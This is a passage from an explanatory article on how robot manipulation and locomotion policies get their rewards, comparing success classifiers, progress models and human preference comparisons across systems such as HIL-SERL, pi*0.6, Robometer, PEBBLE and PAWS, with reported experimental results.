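For most tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of practice attempts and a comparable number of corrections. The people contributed about as much in both cases, so the large difference comes from what the algorithm did with their help. A reward that carries only one bit of information, success or failure, was enough to turn mediocre imitation into a reliable skill. (For the Jenga and pan tasks, where a person can't usefully intervene, the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead.)

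The success signal alone would not have been enough. When Luo, Xu and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections on three tasks, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping the object, 48% of the time at inserting the memory card and never at fitting the dashboard panel. On the difficult tasks, the robot needed corrections to reach the successes that a sparse reward depends on.

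HIL-SERL's policies also became faster than the imitation policies, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. The reward has no term for speed, but the algorithm discounts later rewards, so an earlier success is worth more. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. The only hand-written term in the reward is a small penalty for using the gripper, which discourages unnecessary opening and closing.

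Recording the classifier examples and demonstrations is quick, but someone has to supervise the robot while it trains, which takes an hour for the easiest tasks and six hours for the timing belt. By that measure, an hour spent comparing clips doesn't seem long. However, neither study compared its system with preference-based rewards, only with imitation learning and other reinforcement learning methods, so we can't tell from them which kind of human help would have achieved more.

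HIL-SERL has since become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares against it on five real tasks and uses the same kind of human input, 20 demonstrations followed by corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes how researchers have since used human corrections to fine-tune large pretrained models. It criticizes existing methods for using reinforcement learning to learn the whole task, including parts that might not need it, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

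### Success labels and time to completion

The large pretrained models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and output movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a training method called Recap, which improved one of these models through practice on real robots.

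The reward requires a person to judge only whether each attempt succeeded:

reward at the last step = 0 after a success, −C after a failure (C is a large number)

reward at every other step = −1

In a successful attempt, the total reward from any moment onwards is minus the number of steps remaining. With 400 steps to go, for example, the total is −400. The formula contains no positions or distances, so it works equally well for tasks involving coffee, cardboard and laundry.

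A single total for a task that takes several minutes gives little information about which movements were good. Recap gets this information from a value function, a neural network that takes the current images and the instruction and predicts the total reward still to come. Training it is straightforward because the correct total for each moment can be calculated from the recordings, using the number of steps left and whether the attempt succeeded. Recap divides the range of possible totals into 201 bins, and the network learns to assign a high probability to the correct one. The totals are scaled to between −1 and 0 for each task, based on the maximum length of an attempt. The result is a progress model, since its prediction rises as the task advances and falls when the robot makes a mistake.

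The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse the robot did than predicted. The computer adds the rewards collected over the next few steps to the new prediction, then subtracts the old prediction. In unscaled numbers, suppose the value function predicts −300, meaning 300 steps to go. The robot works for 50 steps, collecting a total reward of −50, and the new prediction is −230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot had fumbled and the new prediction were −290, the advantage would be −50 − 290 + 300 = −40.

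Recap then labels each action in the training data. If the advantage is above a threshold set for the task, the model receives the words "Advantage: positive" along with its instruction, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, together with their labels. When the robot is used after training, the software gives the model the positive label, and the model produces the kind of action that went with that label in training. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the person chose good actions. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts that ordinary imitation would have to either discard or copy.

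Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. After the model practised on the robot, its throughput more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failures roughly halved. The final success rate was at least 90% on every task except varied laundry, where they measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. They also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and assemble boxes for real packaging in a factory.

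The robots practiced fairly little by the standards of reinforcement learning. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 uncorrected attempts on four robots raised throughput by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 uncorrected attempts and 360 corrected ones. Box assembly throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

The reward was only part of the reason for these gains. The researchers also trained the policy on the same data in two other ways, and both produced far lower throughput on T-shirts and shorts. This is another reason to keep the learning algorithm the same when comparing rewards.

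In one experiment, the researchers placed a T-shirt so that the original policy often folded it with the collar facing down, then counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, with no new demonstrations or corrections. A stricter definition of success was enough to teach this aspect of fold quality, which one might expect to require preference comparisons.

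Success labels can also contain a lot of human judgement. For the reported success rates, raters scored each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combined these scores into one yes-or-no label.

### Progress models

Demonstrations also have flaws, because people steering a robot through a delicate task slow down, hesitate and fumble, and a policy that copies them learns to do the same. *GR-RL* (2025) addresses this problem in shoe lacing, where a robot must pass a soft lace through several small holes. It uses a learned progress model to filter out poor demonstrations before the policy copies them, then improves the policy through reinforcement learning. The final system succeeds 83.3% of the time, and its developers believe it is the first learned model to thread a lace through several eyelets.

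SERL and HIL-SERL need a new classifier for each task. A general reward model would avoid this by evaluating performance on any task from a video and a written instruction. Three such models appeared in early 2026, all built on vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text.

TOPReward, from February, requires no extra training. It prompts an existing model to judge whether a video shows the completed task, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. RoboReward, from January, trains a model to give each recording a progress score from 1 to 5. Its developers created examples of failure by pairing recordings with instructions that the robot had not followed.

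*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress scores with comparisons. The model, released in March, learned from more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, plus some of people. In a successful demonstration, the target for progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the halfway point counts as 0.5. This doesn't work for failed attempts. A robot that picks up a cup, drops it and picks it up again has no obvious progress curve, and asking people to draw one for thousands of failures would cost too much. But it is easy to say that a failed attempt was worse than a successful one.

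The training program builds such comparisons according to three rules.

- **Different outcomes.** It takes two recordings with the same instruction, such as an expert demonstration and a failed attempt, and marks the more successful one as better. If both have progress scores, the higher score wins.
- **Different tasks.** It takes recordings of two tasks and picks one of the two instructions. The recording that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress of zero, however skilful it was.
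- **Rewound video.** It takes part of a good demonstration and plays some of it backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The normal version wins.

The program, not a person, compares the two recordings by applying rules to the instructions and success labels that came with them. It also reduces each recording to eight frames, because otherwise the model might learn to rate recordings by their length.

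Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether the comparisons helped by measuring how well different versions of the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. The test recordings came from three institutions and were new to all the models.

| Model | What it learned from | Rank correlation |
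|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | No training specific to rewards | 0.13 |
| RoboReward (smaller version) | Progress scores from 1 to 5 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, reduced version | Progress only | 0.31 |
| Robometer, reduced version | Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Robometer, full version | Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 |

Adding comparisons brought the largest improvement, even though, with failed attempts left out, the program could draw them only from the remaining recordings. The Robometer paper ran this test on its own recordings, so an independent test would be useful. When Robometer was trained on RoboReward's data, its lead over the smaller RoboReward model shrank to 0.55 against 0.50. Much of its lead therefore comes from its larger collection of recordings.

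Better rankings also led to better robot performance. The researchers took an existing vision-language-action model that succeeded at a simple task 20% of the time and let it practise on a real arm for up to 45 minutes. Its success rate rose to 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the two rewards is six trials on the simple task, which could partly be luck, and ten on the two-stage task. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

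Another experiment compared Robometer's reward with a sparse reward and with RoboReward. A robot arm of a type absent from Robometer's training data learned two tasks from a mixture of good and poor demonstrations. It succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer's reward as with the better of the two alternatives. This is evidence that frequent feedback on progress can work better on real robots than a signal that only marks success.

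### Comparisons of progress and comparisons of manner

Robometer's results are evidence for learning from comparisons, but they provide little evidence about human preferences, because a comparison doesn't have to involve a preference. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and it succeeds in one recording but drops the cup in another. A program that knows the outcomes can pick the better recording without using anyone's preferences. But if the robot succeeds in both recordings, slamming the cup down in one and placing it gently in the other, the outcomes are identical, so picking the better recording requires judging how the robot put the cup down.

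Robometer's first rule compares only recordings that differ in outcome or progress, so it doesn't compare slamming a cup down with placing it gently if both count as complete. The model may still learn something about good manner from its expert demonstrations, but its training never directly rewards one successful style over another. A project could benefit from this method without collecting any human preferences.

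Models can also supply comparisons of progress. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a large vision-language model score robot recordings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons contradicted each other in about 20% of the pairs that had both. In one example, the model scored one recording 2 and another 3, but rated the first one better when comparing them directly. The researchers trusted the comparison because they found that comparisons agreed with human judgements better than scores did. They removed the contradiction by averaging the two scores to 2.5 and rounding up, which gave both recordings a 3. This supports the old argument that comparing is easier than scoring, here for a machine, but the researchers were still asking the model how well the robot had carried out the task.

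The word "preference" in a robotics paper's title or summary is therefore a poor guide to whether the paper supports the claim that human preferences make better rewards. Readers have to check who or what chose the preferred option, and by what criteria.

### Reward sources in a sample of systems

The table below lists the systems described so far that ran on real robots. They are only a sample, so the table can't show what share of projects uses each kind of reward.

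| System | Where the policy practised | Source of the reward | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, circuit board | Real robot | Hand-written success test | 20 demonstrations |
| SERL, cable and loose object | Real robot | Success classifier | 20 demonstrations per task |
| HIL-SERL | Real robot | Success classifier, with a small gripper penalty on some tasks | 20 to 30 demonstrations, usually corrections |
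| π\*0.6 | Real robot | Human success labels and number of steps | Demonstrations, optional corrections |
| Robometer with online practice | Real robot | General model of progress and success | Resetting the scene |
| Robot hand (Field and colleagues) | Simulation | Shaped formula by people or language models | Prompts and a measure of success |
| Four-legged Go2 (Sadikoglu and colleagues) | Simulation | Reward code by language models | Description of the gait |
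| Fetch arm (2019 study) | Simulation | One demonstration and 15 comparisons | None reported beyond these |

GR-RL is missing because its progress model filters demonstrations, which is a different job from supplying the reward during practice.

In the table, shaped rewards appear only in the rows for simulation. Walking robots also usually practise in simulation, whether they learn from a formula or a reference motion. In the rows for real robots, the reward comes from a judgement of success or progress, and people help mainly by demonstrating and correcting. Some real robots have learned from people's comparisons, including an industrial arm that learned to hand over bottles, but none of the manipulation systems in the table that practised on hardware relied on them.

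For an arm that practises on a real workbench, a fair test would therefore compare a preference-based reward with a success detector and 20 or 30 demonstrations, giving each approach the same number of hours of human attention. For a walking robot trained in simulation, the right comparison is still a carefully tuned formula.

### Rough, slow and unsafe successes

A success detector gives the same reward to every attempt that passes. The time penalty in π\*0.6 distinguishes successful attempts only by speed. Suppose a robot can fold a shirt roughly in 3,000 steps or neatly in 4,000, and both count as successes. The rough fold earns about −3,000 and the neat fold about −4,000, so training favours the rough fold. Discounting has the same effect in HIL-SERL. These rewards discourage slow work, but they can also encourage haste when the definition of success allows it.

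Engineers can control how a robot moves without putting it in the reward. SERL, for example, protects delicate parts through the software that drives the arm's motors. The policy chooses a target position ten times a second, and a faster controller pulls the arm towards it like a spring. A target deep inside a solid surface would make the arm push hard enough to break something, so the controller limits how far ahead of the arm the target can be. This limits the force and protects parts such as a connector's pins, even if the policy hasn't learned to be gentle.

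Such limits work when an engineer can name and measure the danger, and a stricter success test works when a person can state the requirement as a yes-or-no question, as with the collar. Neither helps much when a robot completes the task in a way people find clumsy or alarming for reasons they can't easily list. Progress models such as Robometer don't fill this gap either. Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grip firmness, and may not detect a problem until it becomes visible. Its developers also say they did not train it to recognise dangerous situations.

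In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested human preferences against success-based training. They give the example of setting a table, where the robot should put the cutlery in the right places without breaking plates or pointing a knife at someone. A photograph of the finished table would show where the cutlery ended up, but not whether the robot had pointed a knife at someone while placing it.

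## What a person's comparison can and cannot convey

A comparison requires little of the person making it. Someone can pick the better of two clips of a limping four-legged robot without knowing which joint is at fault, steering twelve joints through a demonstration, or deciding whether the limp deserves a 4 or a 5 out of 10. People also notice things that the designer of a reward formula left out. In *Preference Transformer*, a human labeller ranked a simulated robot lower after it flipped over in a maze, while a synthetic labeller favoured it for being closer to the goal.

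However, the premise that people judge reliably by comparing requires both that comparisons be easy and that the answers convey to the learning algorithm what the person cares about. Even a careful, honest answer can fail to convey this.

### Clips that differ in several ways

Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot carrying a full cup across a table. In the first, the robot takes four seconds and spills a little. In the second, it takes eight seconds, spills nothing and passes close to a lamp. If the person picks the second clip, they may care about spills, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for slow movement or for passing close to the lamp.

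A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. The 900 comparisons used to train the 2017 backflip carried at most 900 bits, about as much as 112 characters of text, and the software had to fit a whole neural network to them.

More comparisons can show whether a person's preference depends on speed or spilling if they include the right clips, such as a slow attempt that spills and a fast one that doesn't. Showing people the pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps to find such clips. But if this robot always spills when it moves fast, no pair of its recordings can separate the two. Researchers can also ask people to compare clips separately on named qualities, such as speed and care.

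### What the judge or the reward model cannot see

A video doesn't show torque, grip force or a drone's control effort, but researchers can display those numbers alongside it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested displaying numbers in a simple grid game where a vehicle drives to a destination. While comparing routes, 39 people saw the total reward each route had earned, 43 saw how far each route fell short of the best possible driving, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but both groups that saw them made choices that followed them more closely than the control group's choices did.

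Outside a game, the program that shows the clips has no access to the true reward, but it could show torque or energy readings from the robot's sensors. A formula can use the same readings, so showing them to a person is useful mainly when the engineer doesn't know how much extra torque or energy a nicer movement is worth. If less torque is simply better, a penalty term takes less work and is more exact than having a person read the number.

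The opposite problem occurs when a person's comparisons depend on something missing from the reward model's input. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated arm that brings food to a patient's mouth on a spoon. A synthetic labeller took the food into account, but the reward model received no information about it. The model could only learn to reward a spoon near the mouth, and the robot trained with it brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food. The robot succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model received information about the food.

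A policy trained on the true reward, which took the food into account, succeeded 99% of the time, even though the robot had no information about the food. On a real arm, the fix is to give the reward model camera images that show the spoon, but this also makes the reward harder to learn.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

The Bradley-Terry formula compares only the total rewards, R1 and R2, collected within the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this goes wrong. In one clip, a fast car heads for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the formula favours the first. Most people would presumably choose the second.

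Knox and colleagues replace the total reward with regret, a measure of how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Let V be the largest total reward that the robot could still collect from a given situation if it acted perfectly from then on. When actions have predictable results, the regret G of a clip with total reward R is

G = V(start) − (R + V(end))

The Bradley-Terry formula then uses −G in place of R:

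P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(−G1) / (exp(−G1) + exp(−G2))

Suppose a robot is five moves away from finishing a folded shirt, and each move costs 1, much as in the reward for π\*0.6. In clip 1 it makes two correct moves, which leaves three. In clip 2 it undoes two earlier folds, which leaves seven. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a probability of 0.5. The regret of clip 1 is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of clip 2 is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore gives clip 1 a probability of 0.98. (When chance affects the result, a more general version compares each action with the best one available, so that bad luck doesn't count against the robot.)

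Knox and colleagues tested both formulas, total reward and regret, on 1,812 comparisons from 50 online workers, who judged the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The workers had already learned what each event was worth in dollars. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 per comparison. The loss was 0.62 with total reward and 0.57 with regret, so regret described people's choices better. Neither described them well, because a loss of 0.57 means the formula typically gave the person's answer a probability of only 57%.

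The choice of formula mattered most when there were few comparisons. The regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the other with roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, but both always did with about 180 or more.

The usual formula can also reward the wrong behavior in tasks that end. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so a reward of −1 per step fits the same answers as well as a reward of +1 per step. But with the first reward the robot should finish quickly, and with the second it should never finish. Making every attempt last the same time avoids this problem, as does using the regret formula.

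To use regret, the software must estimate V for each reward function it considers, which is manageable on a small grid but much harder for an arm with cameras. The formula also relies on people recognising the best behaviour when they see it, and they may not if the machine has twelve joints and isn't built like a human.

The wrong formula does more harm in some tasks than in others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies software that assumes people compare by total reward when they actually compare by regret. The software learns a score for how good each action was and treats it as the reward. If the score were exact, the best action would always score 0 and every other action would score less, so a robot that maximised it would still behave correctly. The robot might behave incorrectly if the score was learned from few answers or had the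 wrong zero point.

A project can also avoid choosing between the formulas by showing people complete attempts that start from the same position. If the task involves no chance, both formulas give the same probabilities, because no reward is left to collect at the end. This suits a short job such as inserting a plug, but complete attempts differ in more ways than two-second clips do, which makes each answer more ambiguous.

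Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to fit the formula instead of changing the formula. They taught ten people to compare routes by total reward and another ten to compare them by regret. Both groups then followed their formula more closely than ten untrained people did. The regret training led to better learned rewards, but the total-reward training led to comparatively poor ones. When participants learned the formula in one game and then compared routes in another, only the total-reward group still followed it more closely than the control group. The regret group reported more trouble staying focused, which suggests that their formula was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar setting. Rewording the question also helped, but reliably only for some combinations of formula and game.

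All of this took place in grid games where the participants had learned the reward beforehand. On a real project, nobody can teach the labellers the reward, because the comparisons are supposed to reveal it.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

Even perfect answers can lead to a bad reward. Tien and colleagues collected 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need 58 hours for each task. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, tested it on comparisons it hadn't seen, and then used it to train a policy. The last column shows what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward.

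| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

With the feeding robot, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so moving it backwards, towards the patient, brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward backward movement instead of closeness. Both rules give the same answers as long as the spoon is in front of the face, but a robot that maximises the learned reward keeps moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't make it good.

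The learning algorithm wasn't at fault, because the learned reward gave this behaviour an average total of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that actually fed the patient. In the separate test with the food, a reward model for the same task had led to 97% success, so results vary considerably with the set-up. A project could still find its reward model 98% correct on new comparisons and end up with a robot that moves the spoon past the patient's ear instead of feeding them.

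Removing irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching robot, which had learned to spin because fast joint movement happened to coincide with high rewards in the recordings. The same change didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position is relevant to its task. The itch-scratching robot improved greatly when the researchers gave the reward model a signal for a successful scratch, but an engineer who has that signal already has a success detector.

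The best general response is again to keep asking for comparisons during training. Tien and colleagues collected theirs in advance, so nobody saw the spoon behind the head and marked it down. On hardware, though, the robot must actually make a mistake before people can judge footage of it.

Researchers can also ask people why they chose a clip. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small box is blue in every comparison, colour alone can account for all the answers, and a reward model may learn to favour a small red box over a large blue one. Adding "because it picks up the large box" removes the ambiguity. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, uses people's reasons along with their preferences.

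1. A language model converts the reason into a direction in an abstract space.
2. The reward model converts each clip into a point in the same space, and splits it into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder.
3. Training pushes the part along the direction to account for the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, it also pushes the remainders of the two clips towards equal reward, so that colour can't explain the choice.

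Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red during training, and they swapped the colours afterwards. They also trained some reward models on a second task in which the larger cube was always blue. The table shows how often each model identified the better clip from either simulator data or camera images.

| Training comparisons | Simulator data, same colours | Simulator data, swapped colours | Images, same colours | Images, swapped colours |
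|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 95% | 60% | 87% | 17% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 99% | 82% | 98% | 71% |

A score of 17% is far worse than guessing, so the models that learned from images without reasons were mostly judging by colour. With reasons and four tasks, the score on images with swapped colours rose to 96%. People wouldn't need to explain every answer. On simulator data with swapped colours, the score was 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, close to the 82% with reasons for all of them.

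These improvements are large, but the researchers designed the problem to have a single cause that is easy to name. A program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and there was no real robot. In a more varied set of tasks, ReCouPLe correctly predicted 66% of the comparisons for a new task, compared with 55% without reasons. Asking for reasons also removes one of the original attractions of comparing, because the person now has to put what is wrong into words. Someone who can say "the cube is larger" has nearly written the formula. Reasons seem most useful when a person can name a quality that no sensor measures, such as a careful grip.

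### Labellers who follow written rules

Researchers often tell labellers what to look for, which makes their answers more consistent. *Preference Transformer* includes its instructions in an appendix. The labellers, who were the researchers themselves, watched pairs of three-second clips and ranked them by these instructions.

| Simulated robot | Goal | What counts against a clip | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
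| Ant in a maze | Reach the goal quickly | Falling, hovering, heading the wrong way | Distance the robot moved |
| Hopper | Go far to the right on little energy | Landing unsteadily | Distance the robot moved |
| Two-legged walker | Go far to the right on little energy | Nearly falling, using one leg, slipping and so on | Distance the robot moved |
| Robot arm | Grasp the object | Nothing further listed | Distance the object moved |

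Most of these criteria would work better as a formula. The simulator measures exactly how far a robot has moved, while a person estimates it by eye. When two clips are nearly tied and the labeller picks the one where the robot went further, that choice is a noisy measurement of distance. Energy use is even worse suited to labelling, because a three-second video shows it only indirectly and the simulator can calculate it from the motor commands. An engineer could also detect a fall from the angle of the body, and one-legged walking from which foot touches the ground.

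The words "unsteadily" and "abnormally" are hard to turn into a written rule. The instructions for the walker give examples of abnormal walking and then add "etc.", so the labeller has to recognise faults that aren't listed. An answer that depends on an unlisted fault contains information that the written rule lacks. The labels therefore still have some value, but only answers of this kind can justify using people, and the study doesn't report what fraction of the answers they were.

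Its results show no clear gain over existing formulas. On the benchmarks' scoring, policies trained on the human labels averaged 84 for the hopper and walker, the same as policies trained on the benchmark reward. They averaged 49 in the mazes, compared with 59 for the benchmark reward, and 75 for the arm, compared with 79. This scoring doesn't count a steadier landing, so it may undervalue the labels. In a better test, an engineer would turn the same instructions into a formula, and people who hadn't read the instructions would judge the resulting robots.

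Speed is a better argument for rule-based labels. Labelling took at most ten minutes for most of the datasets and one to two hours for the rest, and few engineers could write and tune a walking reward in ten minutes. A person applying a rule can also replace missing sensors. If a real robot has no motion tracking, a person can judge which of two attempts moved an object further, although a success detector or a marker on the floor may provide that measurement more easily.

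### Judges who disagree

Without written rules, people judge by their own standards. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a delivery robot that passes them briskly, and 40 prefer one that slows down. A single reward fitted to all their answers scores the brisk style higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model records the split accurately. But the robot maximises its reward, so unless something else outweighs this difference, it passes everyone briskly, including the 40 people who prefer it to slow down.

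One person's answers also vary. Tien and colleagues added several kinds of human-like error to their synthetic labels, such as flipping one answer in ten. The policies became much worse, although the reward models still predicted unseen comparisons well. One group of reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. When real people give conflicting answers, it is hard to tell different tastes from a mistake.

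In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between one reward for everybody and one for each person. Their method, PREC, first learns from unlabelled recordings how the robot's movements unfold. It then sorts users into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward model to each group's labels. It alternates between moving each user to the group whose model best explains their answers and refitting the models. Users outside a group still have a small influence on its reward model, which prevents the model for a group of two or three people from fitting their mistakes.

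The participants were 30 simulated users, each a program with its own weights for three qualities, such as stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait. They rated single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Each user rated 50 clips of a simulated hopper and walker, and 100 clips of two other simulated robots. In some tests, Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the ratings to imitate human error.

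They measured satisfaction by applying each user's own weights to the behaviour of the robot that served their group. With error-free ratings and three or five groups, PREC achieved higher average satisfaction on all four robots than a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user. The least satisfied 30% of users also did better. These advantages largely persisted with the altered ratings. A method designed to fit one reward to conflicting answers tended to beat simple pooling but did worse than grouping users.

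Grouping didn't satisfy everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction with the hopper averaged 0.77 across tests with two, three and five groups, and 0.59 among the least satisfied. For the many-legged Ant, the averages were 0.47 and 0.17.

The simulated users make the problem easier because every user's taste is a weighted sum of the same three formulas. An engineer who knew the formulas could offer three sliders instead of using reward learning. Real people may disagree about qualities that nobody has written down, or want different things on different days. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

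## Why most preference-based results stay in simulation

The third premise is that a project with a real robot can gather enough human judgements. Most research on preference-based rewards doesn't test this, because the robot is simulated and a program makes the judgements. This is a sensible way to design an algorithm, but the scores are weak evidence that people's preferences would improve a physical robot. Many of the scores also depend on more comparisons than a project with hardware could easily collect.

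### The standard benchmark

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by Kimin Lee and three colleagues, shows why researchers use programs instead of people to label preferences. Lee's team tested two algorithms on four simulated tasks with six synthetic labellers and ran each combination ten times, for up to 480 training runs. At 1,000 comparisons per run and 15 seconds per comparison, human labellers would have needed up to 2,000 hours.

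In the basic test, researchers hide a task's hand-engineered reward from the learning algorithm. A synthetic labeller answers the comparisons, always preferring the behaviour that the hidden reward scores higher. On walking tasks, the researchers score the finished policy with the same reward, then divide by the score of a policy trained directly on that reward. A result of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the reward itself. On arm tasks, they count successes.

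The other five labellers imitate human failings and habits. One sometimes gives the wrong answer, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip. Both algorithms often did badly when labellers made mistakes. On the four-legged robot, they learned more from a labeller that declared ties or skipped unhelpful pairs than from one that always chose a winner. But all six labellers start from the same formula, so none can favour a quality that the formula omits.

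*B-Pref* also makes learning easier than it would be on many real robots. The algorithms receive direct measurements instead of camera images, and the hidden rewards are detailed formulas rather than simple signals of success.

### PEBBLE and its label budgets

Many later methods build on PEBBLE, which Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021. It changes the method of Christiano and colleagues in two ways. First, before anyone compares clips, the robot practises reaching as many different situations as it can, so that the first clips show more than random movement. Second, the robot learns from old experience as well as new, so whenever the reward model changes, the software recalculates the reward for everything the robot has done so far.

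In *B-Pref*, PEBBLE beat an updated version of the 2017 method on most tasks, with the largest gains on the arm. Both algorithms had the same initial practice, so it can't explain the difference.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran PEBBLE with different numbers of synthetic comparisons and proposed an improvement. The percentages below compare each method with a policy trained directly on the hidden reward.

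| Simulated task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 60% | 91% |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 25% | 61% |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 62% | 75% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 64% | 71% |
| Humanoid standing up | 5,000 | 6% | 16% |
| Humanoid standing up | 10,000 | 77% | 93% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, which often varied widely. Even so, the number of comparisons needed clearly depends on the robot and the task. A simple walker needs about a hundred, while a humanoid needs thousands just to learn to stand.

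Most of the improvement comes from asking about more recent behaviour. PEBBLE selects the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, and many of these show things the robot no longer does. Hu and colleagues choose pairs only from the latest attempts, usually the last ten. Their method also trains the policy more heavily on those attempts and cuts each labelled clip into shorter pieces to get more training data. When they took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the robot's whole history instead, performance fell.

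### A method from 2026

Newer methods make better use of a small number of comparisons, but the usual test has changed little. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that judgments of whole clips don't determine the reward for each moment. For example, if the rewards for a clip's three moments should total 3, the reward model can assign them 1, 1 and 1, or 5, −1 and −1. Both fit the person's answer equally well, but they train the policy differently.

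PAWS avoids this problem by using only the clip's total. The policy learns to copy recorded clips, and better clips count for more:

weight of a clip = exp(A / λ)

A is the clip's learned total score, and λ controls how selective the copying is. A clip with a score of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as a clip with a score of 0 when λ = 1, but only 2.7 times as much when λ = 2. On the arm tasks, the software sets λ so that the equivalent of about 10% of the clips determines what the policy learns.

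PAWS trains the policy entirely on clips from existing recordings, so the robot doesn't practise during training. This would be an advantage on hardware if someone had recorded both good and bad attempts. Taranovic and colleagues recorded four simulated policies for each task, ranging from poor to expert. Their synthetic labeller preferred the clip whose actions the expert policy was more likely to take. The expert had learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires a reward, so the labels still depended on a reward function.

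The table shows average success on ten simulated arm tasks.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without a learned score | 46% | 57% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS, two versions | 51% to 52% | 78% |

The expert policies succeeded in about 95% of attempts on average, so PAWS recovered much of their skill from 500 comparisons but didn't match it.

Taranovic and colleagues also collected answers from ten people outside the team, who each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. On door opening, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for copying. On button pressing, the difference from Preference Transformer was only two percentage points. This is encouraging for 50 human answers, but both tasks have a clear test for success, and the robot was simulated. The researchers have left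 larger tests with noisier human feedback for future work.

### Recovering a reward and improving on it

Tests with synthetic labels can still help a project plan how many answers to collect. If 150 answers are enough to recover a walking reward, a similar number might be enough to learn a person's wishes, as long as those wishes are about as simple as the reward. But the tests can count an improvement as a failure. Suppose the walking reward measures speed and posture but ignores noise, and two policies differ only in that one stamps and the other steps quietly. The synthetic labeller rates them equal, and their final scores are the same. If the quiet policy is slightly slower, the labeller always prefers the stamping one, which also gets the higher final score.

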